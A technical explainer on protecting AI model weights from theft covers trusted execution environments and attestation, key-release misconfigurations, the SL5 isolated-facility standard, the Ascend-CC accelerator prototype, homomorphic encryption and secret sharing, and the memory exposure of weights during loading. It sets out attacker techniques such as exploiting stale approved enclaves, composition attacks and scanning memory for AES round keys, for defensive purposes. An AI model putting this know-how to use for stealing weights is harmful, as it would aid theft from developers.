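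Attestation also complicates software updates. Any change to the program changes its measurement, and servers running the new version cannot obtain the key until the developer approves the new measurement. The developer has to do this before updating the servers, and then remove the old measurement afterward.

### Extending the protected area to the accelerator

Large models run on accelerators, which are separate from the server's main processor (CPU). If only the CPU had a TEE, the weights would lose their protection on the way to the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two designs for accelerators with built-in TEEs.

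One design puts a single trusted execution environment (TEE) on the accelerator, which produces its own attestation, obtains the data key and decrypts the weights in its memory. The CPU only forwards encrypted data, so an intruder who controls the CPU cannot read the data. This design is the closest to what OpenAI proposed.

This design uses two trusted execution environments (TEEs), one on the CPU and one on the accelerator. The program in the CPU's TEE obtains the data key and decrypts the weights. It then re-encrypts them with a key that the two devices share and sends them to the accelerator, which decrypts them. The weights are readable inside both TEEs, so a flaw in either could expose them.

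NVIDIA's reference design has two TEEs, one on the CPU and one on the GPU. In NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the software that runs the model sits inside a confidential virtual machine on the CPU and decrypts the weights there once the key arrives. The CPU needs protection because this software handles the readable weights before the GPU does. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), which describes a Stanford group's prototype on an NVIDIA H100, gives the same reason. NVIDIA's design then re-encrypts the data and passes it to the GPU through a "bounce buffer", an area of memory that both devices can reach.

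The KMS should therefore require evidence from both the CPU and the GPU. Recent NVIDIA GPUs sign a report on their own state with a private key that NVIDIA fuses into each chip at manufacture. That report does not cover the software on the CPU, so a genuine GPU attached to a malicious host program might pass a check of the GPU alone. Intel recommends attesting the CPU and GPU together because the GPU's TEE depends on the CPU's TEE to establish trust in the GPU and manage the data that passes between them.

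Large models create a further problem because 2 TB of weights do not fit on one accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left the links between accelerators out of their design. NVIDIA's first generally available confidential mode for its B200 chip gave each virtual machine only one GPU. NVIDIA now supports groups of up to eight GPUs with encrypted links between them. VentureBeat reported that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 system, announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

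Some accelerators have no TEE. A developer can still attach such an accelerator to the CPU's TEE and use hardware controls to block all other access to the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is "not airtight", because the weights travel from the CPU to the accelerator unencrypted. The accelerator also needs memory protection and a way to turn off its debugging features.

### Why the approved program needs checking

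Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether that program is safe. The program needs access to the decrypted weights. If it had a bug that wrote them to a log, or a hidden feature that sent them elsewhere, its measurement would still match the approved one and the KMS would still release the key.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want the program to do as little as possible. It should load a model, run it, return the output, and communicate with the host through one narrow channel. It should contain no secrets of its own, because the program file is not encrypted and anyone who obtains it can reverse-engineer it. A general-purpose loader can serve many different models and may rarely need to change, which makes a thorough audit more worthwhile.

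The audit starts with the source code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the developer and the cloud provider own the code jointly, or publish it so that customers can inspect it too. The developer checks the code for ways the weights could leak, while the others check it for ways customer data could leak.

But servers run a compiled program, not source code, and an attacker who controls the build machine could add something that no reader of the source would see. A *reproducible build* lets others check for this. One party compiles the program and publishes the result, and the others compile the same source and check that they get an identical file. If even one byte differs, they investigate before approving the measurement. Every stage has to be reproducible, including the packaging of the program for the TEE. This is hard because build tools often insert timestamps or arrange files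 in a different order each time.

If a reproducible build is not practical, the parties can use analysis tools to compare the compiled program with its source, or adopt a program that an independent group has built and checked. They also need to limit and inspect the outside software they use. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk showing that one set of tools for building TEE programs was downloaded over an unencrypted connection. An attacker on the network could have replaced the tools and used them to replace the program.

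NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* is less strict. It says the parties usually don't need unrestricted access to each other's source code and can instead agree on signed files, measurements, permitted network connections and logging rules. It reserves source review and reproducible builds for cases that need high assurance. This is reasonable when the model's developer also builds the program, as in NVIDIA's design, because the developer already has the source. But a signature only shows who approved a program, and a dishonest employee or a compromised build machine could get a bad one signed. For weights that a state might want, two teams at the same company could build the program separately and compare the results.

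An audit of the loader also doesn't cover the software inside the chips. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece together how the H100 generation works from scattered documents and its own experiments, because NVIDIA had not published full specifications. *OpenPcc* (2026) similarly objects that the closed design of Google's Private AI Compute makes its security promises hard for outsiders to verify.

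### Mistakes that undo the protection

A developer can buy sound hardware and still configure it in a way that leaks the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list many such mistakes, and four of them concern the conditions for releasing a key.

**Debug mode.** Some TEEs have a debug mode that lets engineers inspect a program during development. An attacker on the host can use the same tools to read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that if a program in debug mode can decrypt the weights, an attacker can probably decrypt them outside the TEE too. The KMS should reject any attestation that reports debug mode, and engineers should test with a dummy model.

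A key policy may contain a rule that allows decryption without attestation, perhaps left over from a test or written for a backup system. An attacker who finds that rule can bypass the TEE. Every rule that permits decryption should require attestation, and the developer should confirm this by trying to get the key in ways that ought to fail. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* includes tests of this kind, such as running an altered program, using a GPU outside confidential mode and trying to run commands inside the protected program.

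The list of network services the program may contact can also be too broad, so a compromised program could send the weights to one of them. The developer should permit only the connections the program needs and review the list with each new version.

Attestation does not stop a compromised administrator from editing a key service's policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker with an administrator's account could change the policy to allow decryption outside the TEE. NVIDIA likewise says its design does not protect against a compromised key-release administrator.

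The basic remedy is to let very few people edit the policy and to protect their accounts well. A developer can also run the KMS outside the cloud account, or inside the TEE, though both are harder to build. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline except when a server needs to load the weights. An attacker who edits the policy would then have to wait until the KMS is next online, and the developer might notice the change first. This would suit a model that runs on a few servers better than one on a large cluster, where some machine restarts every day.

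An attacker can exploit an old program that is still approved to receive the key. Suppose a developer finds a serious flaw in version 3 of its loader and moves all its servers to version 4, but leaves version 3 on the approved list. An attacker who controls a host can then start version 3 there. The KMS releases the key because the hardware is genuine and the measurement is correct, and the attacker uses the flaw to read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "bring your own vulnerable enclave" (*enclave* is another word for a TEE).

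The developer should remove a program's approval as soon as it goes out of use, and urgently if it has a security flaw. Removal prevents new key releases but cannot recall a data key the program has already received. If an attacker may have used the flaw before the removal, the developer should treat that key as stolen.

The scheme also assumes that no unencrypted copy of the weights exists elsewhere. Training outside a TEE leaves readable weights on the training cluster, and a thief would target that cluster instead. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the developer either secure the training machines as well as possible and destroy the readable copy once it has encrypted the weights for inference, or train the model inside a TEE. They leave the design of such confidential training to others.

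### What is available in 2026

Cloud customers can already buy most of the parts. Lugani and Narjala reported in June that Google's Confidential Space had generally available support for NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, which include the H100. Google's confidential machines with the RTX PRO 6000, a newer Blackwell GPU, were only in preview. Red Hat's confidential containers for companies' own servers were ready for production, but their support for NVIDIA GPUs was still a technology preview.

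NVIDIA then launched Confidential Bare Metal, a product aimed at the leading AI developers, on October 21, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). A developer rents whole physical servers from a cloud company and manages its own software on them, while the hardware protects the model from the servers' owner. NVIDIA also extended confidential computing to its Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks and some Rubin systems. CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure and other cloud companies support its confidential computing products.

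Many of the services built on this hardware are meant mainly to protect customers' data. In September, Cohere, a Canadian AI company, began selling an encrypted version of Model Vault, its service for running models on dedicated machines. The encrypted version is meant to prevent everyone involved, including Cohere, from reading customers' prompts and the model's responses, according to Cohere's *Security Model*. The TEE that protects this data also shields the weights from the cloud operator, but Cohere's own staff may have other copies. Kerner (2026) reported in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that Cohere planned to publish the source code of the whole serving system for independent audit. Cohere also plans to add Confidential Bare Metal to the service.

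Protecting weights on a customer's own machines is at an earlier stage. In September, OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released a draft standard called Weight Custody Manifest, which lets a developer attach release conditions to an encrypted model and withdraw access later. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that OPAQUE had run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. But the public demonstration uses made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key, and the standard's 91 tests skip the cryptographic checks on the GPU. Passing the tests shows that the software follows the standard's rules, but the developer still has to test the hardware separately.

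There is less public evidence about the most valuable weights. OpenAI's 2024 document is a set of proposals, and the Pattern Labs and Anthropic paper is a reference design. Neither reports that OpenAI or Anthropic protects its production models this way. The essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* gave a roughly 70 percent chance that both companies would launch confidential services for users by mid-2027.

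One obstacle is that the largest developers use several kinds of chip. Anthropic trains and runs its models on Amazon's and Google's accelerators as well as NVIDIA's. Google's accelerators did not yet support confidential computing when elsiejang1 wrote *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. A developer that runs the same model on all three has to protect the weights on each.

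## The case for isolated facilities and accelerators that keep their own keys

Releasing a key only to verified hardware is no safer than the hardware itself. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that today's commercial accelerators could protect weights from a leading state. They want developers to isolate their facilities and to start pressing chipmakers now for accelerators that hold their own keys.

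The first draft of the SL5 standard appeared in March 2026, written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded a year earlier. Contributors included OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, though they did not necessarily endorse every part. Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report that defined the security levels, holds a similar view. He wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of a leading model and defend it against a top-priority state operation.

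### A network with a slow exit

The standard describes a network that may join several sites but has no outside connections. It contains smaller networks called *Weight Enclaves*, which hold the most sensitive models and every machine that works directly on their weights. ("Enclave" here means a network, not a TEE.) Each Weight Enclave must be in a single facility, and only tested, signed code may run there.

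Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so that copying a model out would take too long even if nobody noticed the attempt. The draft doesn't set a speed. Suppose a developer wanted the theft of a trillion-parameter model, compressed to 0.6 TB, to take at least a year:

600,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 31,536,000 seconds ≈ 19,000 bytes per second

At roughly 4 bytes per token, that leaves room for about 4,800 tokens a second of legitimate output. A company with thousands of AI agents working on research could easily produce more. Thiergart and colleagues therefore suggest processing outputs inside the enclave, for example by removing the model's reasoning and sending out only the answer.

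Neither this limit nor RAND's hourly limit can stop a data key from leaking, so the key has to stay in hardware that does not reveal it. RAND treated an isolated network and HSM-like devices as alternatives at SL5, but the new standard requires both isolation and accelerators that keep their own keys.

### The cryptographic requirements

The standard takes the form of additions to NIST's catalog of security controls, in which every control has a code. These are the main additions on cryptography:

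| Control | Subject | Addition for SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| SC-8(1) | Data in transit | Accelerators encrypt all traffic between chips; encryptors validated to FIPS 140-3 Level 3 protect links between sites |
| SC-8(5) | Cables | Hardened, alarmed lines for all enclave traffic that leaves the guarded area, even if it is encrypted |
| SC-13 | Choice of cryptography | Level 3 for the network encryptors; existing frameworks and company policy for everything else |
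| SC-28(3) | Key storage | A secure element in each accelerator that the host cannot access, and an identity key set at manufacture |
| SC-29 | Diversity | At least two encryptors from different suppliers, in series, on each link between sites |
| SC-49 | Separation by hardware | The accelerator, not the host, controls which parts of its memory the host can reach |

Weights arrive at the accelerator encrypted. The accelerator must block the host's access to the relevant memory before it decrypts them, and it must finish encrypting any output before it restores that access. Otherwise, a malicious host could copy the unencrypted data. The identity keys let accelerators authenticate each other directly, so the host cannot add a fake one to the group.

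The standard also requires tamper protection for the accelerator's computing cores and memory, because both hold readable data while the model runs. Together they are a much larger area to protect than the inside of an HSM.

The draft covers only measures that take years to arrange, so it adds little on day-to-day key management. It mentions SC-12, NIST's control for creating and managing keys, only in connection with signing software. It covers the storage of keys under SC-28, the control for data at rest, but not the encryption of checkpoints. A developer would still need the wrapping keys, backups and rotation of an ordinary HSM-based system.

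### Links and couriers between sites

On a link between sites, one encryptor encrypts the data and a second encrypts the result. A matching pair at the other end reverses both steps. An attacker who finds a flaw in one supplier's device still has to break the other's. This follows the "Rule of Two" in an NSA program for protecting classified data with commercial products. It works less well if both devices contain the same cryptographic library or chip. The standard does not rule this out, since it requires only different manufacturers.

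FIPS 140-3 Level 3 may not be enough against a leading state. The alternative is *Type 1* equipment, which the NSA certifies for protecting classified information. Only the government and its contractors can get it. Thiergart and colleagues consider Type 1 the higher standard and say it may be preferable if the government cooperates, but they leave open whether Level 3 would be enough.

The case for Level 3 is that a private company can buy Level 3 devices without government help, and that the NSA accepts two layers of approved commercial encryption for some classified data. But a FIPS certificate shows only that a device passed a fixed set of tests. The attacker this standard assumes is years ahead of public research and may know of flaws those tests miss.

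The choice affects research data and model outputs more than whole models, because the standard forbids direct network connections between Weight Enclaves. Any transfer above the speed limit has to go on encrypted physical media, such as drives carried by a courier. This creates a new risk that a thief could copy a drive to get the encrypted weights while an accomplice sends the key out over the slow link. The draft calls for physical safeguards but doesn't specify how to send the key. The developer could wrap it for a specific HSM or accelerator at the destination, so that nobody could read it on the way.

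### The objection to current accelerators

Thiergart and colleagues criticize NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs because their memory isolation and code verification depend on a TEE on the CPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) largely confirm this in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*. The GPU verifies its own firmware, but the driver in the CPU's confidential virtual machine sets up the encrypted session with the GPU. NVIDIA also sends the decryption key to that virtual machine, so an attacker who broke the CPU's TEE could take the weights without attacking the GPU.

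The standard also says that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. That claim is too broad, since NVIDIA's threat model covers basic physical attacks, such as a probe on the connection between CPU and GPU, and excludes only "sophisticated" ones. The exclusion still matters here because a state could mount a sophisticated attack.

NVIDIA has since added the encrypted links between GPUs that Hopper's eight-GPU mode lacked. But according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*, the CPU is still part of the protected system even in the newer Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA lists as in full production. The main objection therefore probably still applies.

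### Ascend-CC: removing the CPU from what must be trusted

There is a working prototype of an accelerator that does not need a trusted CPU. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *Ascend-CC*, modified the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A so that the host handles only encrypted weights and data. The chip has a root key, fused in at manufacture, and a small HSM of its own. It runs a model like this:

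1. The model's owner and the accelerator agree on a secret key by exchanging messages through the untrusted host. The accelerator proves its identity and reports its firmware, then stores the key in its HSM. The user agrees on a separate key, because the user and the owner may not trust each other.
2. The owner encrypts the weights and the *operators*, the small programs that perform steps such as matrix multiplication. The owner also computes a tag over the operators in their correct order.
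3. The host copies the encrypted files to the accelerator and tells it to run the model.
4. The accelerator removes the host's access to that memory, and starts decrypting only once its memory manager confirms this.
5. It checks that the host has queued the right operators in the right order, then decrypts the weights.
6. It runs the model and encrypts the output with the user's key. Only then can the host read the output.

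Checking the order of operators prevents what Thiergart and colleagues call a composition attack, in which each operator is permitted but the combination leaks data. For example, a malicious host could insert a copy operator that adds part of the weights to the model's output. According to the standard, current commercial products have no defense against this. A developer whose chips lack such a check could allow only *fused* programs, which combine many operators into one, after verifying that no program or combination of programs can leak data.

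In tests on Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the protection generally slowed a loaded model by less than 0.1 percent. But the prototype protects only one 910A chip, which has 32 GB of memory, and 2 TB of weights would need at least 63 of them. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues acknowledge in *GuardAIn*, a later version of the design, that splitting a model across chips would require dedicated encryption hardware. Links between 910A chips carry 60 GB per second, but the processor cores that do the encryption can encrypt at most 6.1 GB per second.

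The later version cannot serve several users at once on one chip, and it lets the host see the model's structure. The largest language model in its training tests had 162 million parameters. To stop physical attacks, it relies on encrypting everything that enters or leaves the chip, but the SL5 standard also requires tamper protection for the memory.

A US developer worried about theft by China is unlikely to buy Huawei chips, so another manufacturer would have to adopt the design. Dhar and colleagues expect many of its principles to work on other accelerators that run models as a queue of tasks.

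### Whether it can be ready in time

The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Six months might be enough to move a model into a finished facility with suitable accelerators, but not to build the facility or design the chips. Chipmakers have to include security features before they send a design to the factory, and Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, an introduction to the project, says that on the default path AI research will probably be automated before anyone reaches SL5.

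The plan also requires a lot of trust in chipmakers. The manufacturer sets the identity keys and signs the firmware, so an attacker who stole its signing key or altered the chips at the factory could bypass the other protections. Outsiders have trouble checking the manufacturer's work, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reports of NVIDIA's confidential computing. The standard requires buyers to test a sample of accelerators, which should reveal a missing feature but could easily miss a well-hidden backdoor.

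Chipmakers and developers may not have enough reason to pay for these measures. Nevo argues that AI companies bear only part of the harm from a theft, and that a company that spends heavily on security when its competitors don't may fall behind them. Nevo wants the US government to fund research on secure hardware and help chipmakers use anti-tamper technology, including some that the government has previously declined to share.

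The restrictions would affect researchers every day. The standard bans interactive coding in Weight Enclaves, so someone studying a model's internals could not try an idea and adjust it on the spot. Each new program would need testing and a signature before it could run. Experiments that don't need direct access to the weights could run elsewhere on the isolated network, with fewer restrictions.

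A model inside an isolated network cannot serve the public, because the network has no outside connections. A developer that also sold access to the same model would need another copy somewhere less secure, and a thief would target that copy. The approach therefore suits models that a company uses only internally.

Training across several sites would be even harder. Developers normally combine gradients after every training step, but under this standard the sites could exchange them only by courier or over a very slow link. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that developers could use a form of reinforcement learning that exchanges gradients once a day on physical media. For a trillion-parameter model, each site would send about 2 TB, which fits on a single drive, so the difficulty is the delay rather than the amount of data. They accept that multi-site training may be infeasible and ask for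 evidence on whether paired encryptors could make long-distance links safe enough.

They answer doubts about timing by saying that developers should start now to keep the option open. A developer can ask for a security feature without committing to move its models into an isolated facility, but if it waits, it may find no suitable chips to buy. This argument is persuasive for protected key storage and encrypted links, which would also be useful at lower security levels.

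The argument is less persuasive for the buildings, which cost far more. Nevo expects full-scale facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars, and proposes starting with small pilot sites that run trained models but do not train new ones from scratch. A pilot could use today's accelerators and rely on guards, isolation and the limit on connection speed to make up for some of the accelerators' weaknesses. It would also show how much useful work a model can do over such a slow connection.

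## The case for computing on weights that stay encrypted

Even an accelerator that keeps its own keys has to decrypt the weights before using them, so an attacker who can read its memory can still steal the model. Cryptographers have developed two ways of running a model without decrypting its weights. *Homomorphic encryption* lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers and get an encrypted result. *Secret sharing* splits every number among several servers, none of which can read it alone.

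With either method, a developer could in principle run its model on a rented server even if the administrator were malicious and there were a probe on the memory. The attacker would see only meaningless numbers, even while the model was running. The developer would not have to trust the chip's manufacturer to keep the weights secret.

*Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference in Practice* (Andreoletti, Rudi et al., 2026) describes TEEs as the practical choice today and homomorphic encryption as the long-term goal. But the paper, like most research in this field, is about protecting users' prompts. Protecting the weights too would make homomorphic encryption much slower than it already is.

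### Adding encrypted numbers

Most recent homomorphic systems for language models use a scheme called CKKS, after its inventors' initials. A toy version shows the idea. The secret key is 123, and all arithmetic wraps around at 10,000, so 10,803 becomes 803 and −1,790 becomes 8,210. To encrypt a weight *w*, the developer picks a random number *a* and a small error *e*, and calculates:

*b* = 100*w* + *e* − 123*a*

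The encrypted weight is the pair (*a*, *b*). To decrypt it, the developer calculates *b* + 123*a*, which leaves 100*w* + *e*, then divides by 100 and rounds off the error.

| Weight | *a* | *e* | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 1 | 8,210 |
| 5 | 42 | 2 | 5,336 |
| Sum | 59 | 3 | 3,546 |

A server that has only the *a* and *b* columns can add them up to get the bottom row. The developer then decrypts the sum: 3,546 + 123 × 59 = 10,803, which wraps around to 803 and rounds to 8.

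The server can also multiply the encrypted weights by ordinary numbers. With inputs of 4 and 2, it gets the pair (152, 3,512), which decrypts to 2,208, or 22 after rounding. That is 4 × 3 + 2 × 5, the kind of weighted sum that makes up most of a neural network's computation.

Without the errors, anyone who knew one weight could work out the key. But the errors grow with each calculation. The weighted sum has an error of 8, and an error above 50 would give the wrong answer. Real systems use far larger numbers and pack thousands of values into each encrypted object.

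### Why a transformer takes so long

Multiplying two encrypted numbers is much harder than adding them. The product contains the square of the secret key, so the result has three parts instead of two, and the server needs extra key material to reduce it to two again. The product also contains the factor of 100 twice. The server can divide by 100 to correct this, but that also lowers the point at which numbers wrap around. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) notes that such steps often account for most of the computation.

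The server can perform only a certain number of successive multiplications, called the *multiplicative depth*, before it must run *bootstrapping*, a slow procedure that makes further multiplications possible without decrypting the data. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) allowed 13 successive multiplications before bootstrapping. Bootstrapping still took 1.78 of the 3.02 seconds the system spent on each layer of Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers.

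A transformer, the design behind most language models, also needs functions beyond simple sums and products. Softmax, for example, turns attention scores into proportions using exponentials and division. CKKS offers only addition, multiplication and rearrangement, so engineers replace these functions with polynomials or repeated approximations. Zirilli, Marincione and colleagues (2026) explain that more repetitions give a more accurate result but use up the depth faster and trigger more bootstrapping.

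The amount of computation also depends on the range of values a polynomial has to cover. Large models produce a few values far bigger than the rest, which widen the range and require a polynomial with more terms. In *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) reduced these outliers without retraining the model. They added fixed tokens to the start of the prompt and rotated the model's internal coordinates to spread large values over many positions.

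Generating text adds a further problem because a model normally looks up each token it produces in a table before producing the next one. *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (2025) points out that under encryption the server cannot see which token the model produced, so it cannot look the token up directly.

### Most systems leave the weights readable

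In the usual arrangement, the user encrypts a prompt with their own key and the server applies unencrypted weights to it. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, state that they do not protect the server's weights. Yu and colleagues aim to keep the weights secret, but only from the user. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) describes keeping the weights on the server as an operational preference, which the encryption does not enforce. A thief who broke into any of these servers could still copy the model.

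Encrypting the weights as well would cost far more. After the first layer, the server would have to multiply encrypted weights by encrypted intermediate results. Fan and colleagues' measurements of an earlier method, THOR, allow a rough estimate of the difference. In one layer of Llama-3-8B, multiplications by readable weights took 36.8 seconds. The attention step, which multiplies encrypted numbers by each other, took 7.3 seconds but involved only about 1/208 as many multiplications:

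208 × 7.3 ÷ 36.8 ≈ 41

Each multiplication of two encrypted numbers therefore took roughly 40 times as long. The slowdown from encrypting weights may be smaller, because attention uses small matrices, which this method handles less efficiently.

Storage would grow too. Yu and colleagues report that the weights of Llama-3-8B, normally about 16 GB, take up hundreds of gigabytes in the form that CKKS needs. Encryption would roughly double that, since each encrypted object has two parts. At the same rate, an encrypted trillion-parameter model would need at least 50 TB.

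The developer would also have to decide who holds the decryption key. *A Privacy-Preserving UAV-Assisted Secure Wireless Communication and Computing System* (2026) describes a drone system that encrypts both the data and the weights under one public key, so whoever has the matching private key can read both. If users had it, any user who obtained the encrypted weights could decrypt them, so a developer worried about theft would have to keep the key. Users would then have to trust the developer with their prompts, as they do today.

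The developer could keep the key on a small, isolated machine that decrypts only the model's answers. An intruder on the main server might send that machine encrypted weights and pass them off as an answer. Homomorphic encryption does not prevent this, because it does not prove that the server did the right calculation. A strict limit on how much the machine decrypts would slow the theft.

### Splitting the weights among servers

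Secret sharing needs no decryption key. To share a weight of 3 between two servers, the developer could give 7,214 to one and 2,789 to the other. Each share looks random on its own, but with the same wrap-around at 10,000, the two add up to 3. If the input is a known number, such as 4, each server multiplies its share by 4. The results, 8,856 and 1,156, add up to 12.

Multiplying a shared weight *w* by a shared input *x* requires communication. A common method relies on a *dealer*, who gives the servers shares of two random numbers, *u* and *v*, and of their product. The servers then reveal *d* = *w* − *u* and *f* = *x* − *v* to each other, which exposes neither secret because *u* and *v* are random. They use this identity:

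*wx* = *uv* + *dv* + *fu* + *df*

Each server can calculate its share of the right-hand side without help from the others. But the servers have to exchange data in every layer, and *LRD-MPC* (2026) reports that matrix multiplication takes 36 to 51 percent of the running time.

The method assumes that the servers do not *collude*, meaning that their operators never combine their shares. An intruder who broke into all the servers could also combine the shares, even if every operator was honest. The dealer must be independent of the servers, since anyone who knows *u* and sees *d* can calculate the weight. A developer could act as its own dealer, because it already knows the weights.

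Putting the two servers at separate sites under separate administrators would make a break-in harder but slow the system down. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) reports running BERT-base, a small language model, in 1.15 seconds on two GPUs, one for each server, and estimates 3.4 seconds over a local network and 9.9 seconds over a long-distance one. It also assumes that both servers follow the protocol, which a server under a state's control might not do.

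Some of these systems do hide the weights. *LRD-MPC* describes model providers splitting their weights among untrusted cloud machines, and *SecureRouter* (2026) keeps a pool of models in secret-shared form. Ma and colleagues treat the weights as public by default, although their method also works with secret-shared weights. With public weights, both servers have a readable copy of the model, so a thief could steal it from either one.

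### Measured speeds

The fastest results for models of useful size come from homomorphic systems that leave the weights readable. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents software that automatically divides homomorphic computation among several GPUs. The review *From Models to Services* (2026) identifies PUMA (2023) as the first secret-sharing system to run a model with 7 billion parameters. PUMA splits both the prompt and the weights among three servers.

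| Source | Model | Hardware | Time | Communication | Weights hidden from servers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B | 8 RTX 4090s | 33 s per output token | Encrypted prompt and answer | No |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 1 A100 | 97 s per output token | Encrypted prompt and answer | No |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 1 H100 | 366 s to read a 128-token prompt | Encrypted prompt and answer | No |
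| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 8 RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 s to read a 128-token prompt | Encrypted prompt and answer | No |
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 2 RTX PRO 6000s | 1.07 s per 128-token pass | 0.78 GB | No, by default |
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion parameters | 2 RTX PRO 6000s | 5.1 s per 128-token pass | 3.9 GB | No, by default |
| PUMA, in *From Models to Services* | 7 billion parameters | 3 servers | About 5 min per output token | Exchanges throughout the run | Yes |

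The times for reading a prompt can't be compared with the times per output token, because a server can process all of a prompt's tokens together but must generate an answer one token at a time. Park and colleagues encrypted only the last 128 of 4,096 prompt tokens. Ma and colleagues' figures exclude preparation, which for GPT-Neo meant generating 66 GB of single-use keys for every pass.

In September 2025, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues concluded in *Confidential LLM Inference* that TEEs were the only viable way to protect a language model while it runs. They measured slowdowns of a few percent for TEEs on an H100. For homomorphic encryption, they relied on earlier research, which reported overheads of up to 10,000 times, with even simple image classifiers taking minutes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic had also judged homomorphic encryption too immature for AI inference.

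Researchers have since run 8-billion-parameter models under homomorphic encryption, so size alone no longer rules the method out, but it is still too slow to be practical. Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20 CKKS systems in *SoK* and found that encrypted inference was still about 10,000 times slower than ordinary inference. The conclusion that only TEEs are practical therefore still holds, especially for protecting weights, because the fastest CKKS systems do not encrypt them.

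### The speed-up that would change this

Chrapek and colleagues use 200 milliseconds per word, roughly human reading speed, as the standard for a usable service. Treating a token as a word, Park and colleagues' system would need to be 165 times faster to meet it. A trillion-parameter model has 125 times as many weights as Llama-3-8B. If the time grows in proportion, the required speed-up on the same hardware is:

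165 × 125 ≈ 20,600

Many models of that size use only some of their weights for each token, which reduces the computation needed. But encryption hides which weights are in use, so the server might have to compute with all of them. If encrypting the weights made each multiplication 40 times slower, the required speed-up would be about 800,000 times.

A developer could reduce the delay by using more hardware, but at an overhead of 10,000 times, it would need 100,000 accelerators to do the work of ten. Even for its most sensitive models, a developer would probably not accept more than a tenfold increase in cost. Homomorphic encryption would become a serious alternative to TEEs if someone ran a trillion-parameter model with encrypted weights at reading speed, on no more than ten times the usual hardware.

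Progress has been fast. Park and colleagues cite a system from December 2025 that took 295 seconds to process a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B on eight H100s. In November 2026, a system from You and colleagues took 25.3 seconds on the same number of H100s, nearly 12 times faster. Four more years at that pace would make it about 20,000 times faster still, but much of the recent gain came from better algorithms and scheduling, which may not keep improving so quickly. At the same pace, an 8-billion-parameter model could generate text as fast as people read in about two years, though its weights would still be unencrypted on the server.

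## Where weights become readable during loading and use

Homomorphic encryption and secret sharing are still too slow for large models, so anyone who runs one has to decrypt its weights. Encryption at rest protects the stored file, but a busy server holds a decrypted copy continuously. The risk depends on where the decrypted weights go, how long they stay there and who can access them.

### One load on a conventional server

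Suppose a developer loads the 2 TB model onto servers with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs each. A B200 has about 183 GB of usable memory, so one server can hold about 1.46 TB and the model needs two servers. Each server downloads half of the encrypted file and requests the data key from the KMS.

The KMS client, the part of the loading program that communicates with the service, receives the key over an encrypted connection and puts it in ordinary memory. AES then expands the 32-byte key into 240 bytes of *round keys*. These follow a fixed mathematical pattern, so an attacker with a copy of the memory can search for them without knowing where they are. An intruder with administrator rights can make such a copy, as can a cloud operator who controls the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Filesystem-level encryption (fscrypt)*, keys in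 memory are also vulnerable to physical attacks and to flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

The program should erase the key once it has decrypted the last chunk. This is difficult in languages such as Python, which can leave copies of the key that the program cannot overwrite. The operating system may also write the key to disk when memory runs short, unless the program locks the memory that holds it.

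The program decrypts the weights in host memory, where the same attackers can read them. If eight workers each decrypt one 64 MiB chunk at a time and then overwrite it, only 512 MiB is readable at any moment. An intruder present for the whole load can still copy every chunk.

The operating system also keeps recently read files in a file cache in spare memory. This cache holds only encrypted chunks if the loading program decrypts the weights, but it holds readable weights if the file system decrypts them. Linux's file encryption does not hide an unlocked file from other users of the machine, so the developer has to rely on ordinary file permissions. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the kernel also frees this memory without wiping it, so parts of a file may be recoverable after the key is removed. Administrators can make the kernel overwrite freed memory, but this slows the machine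 down.

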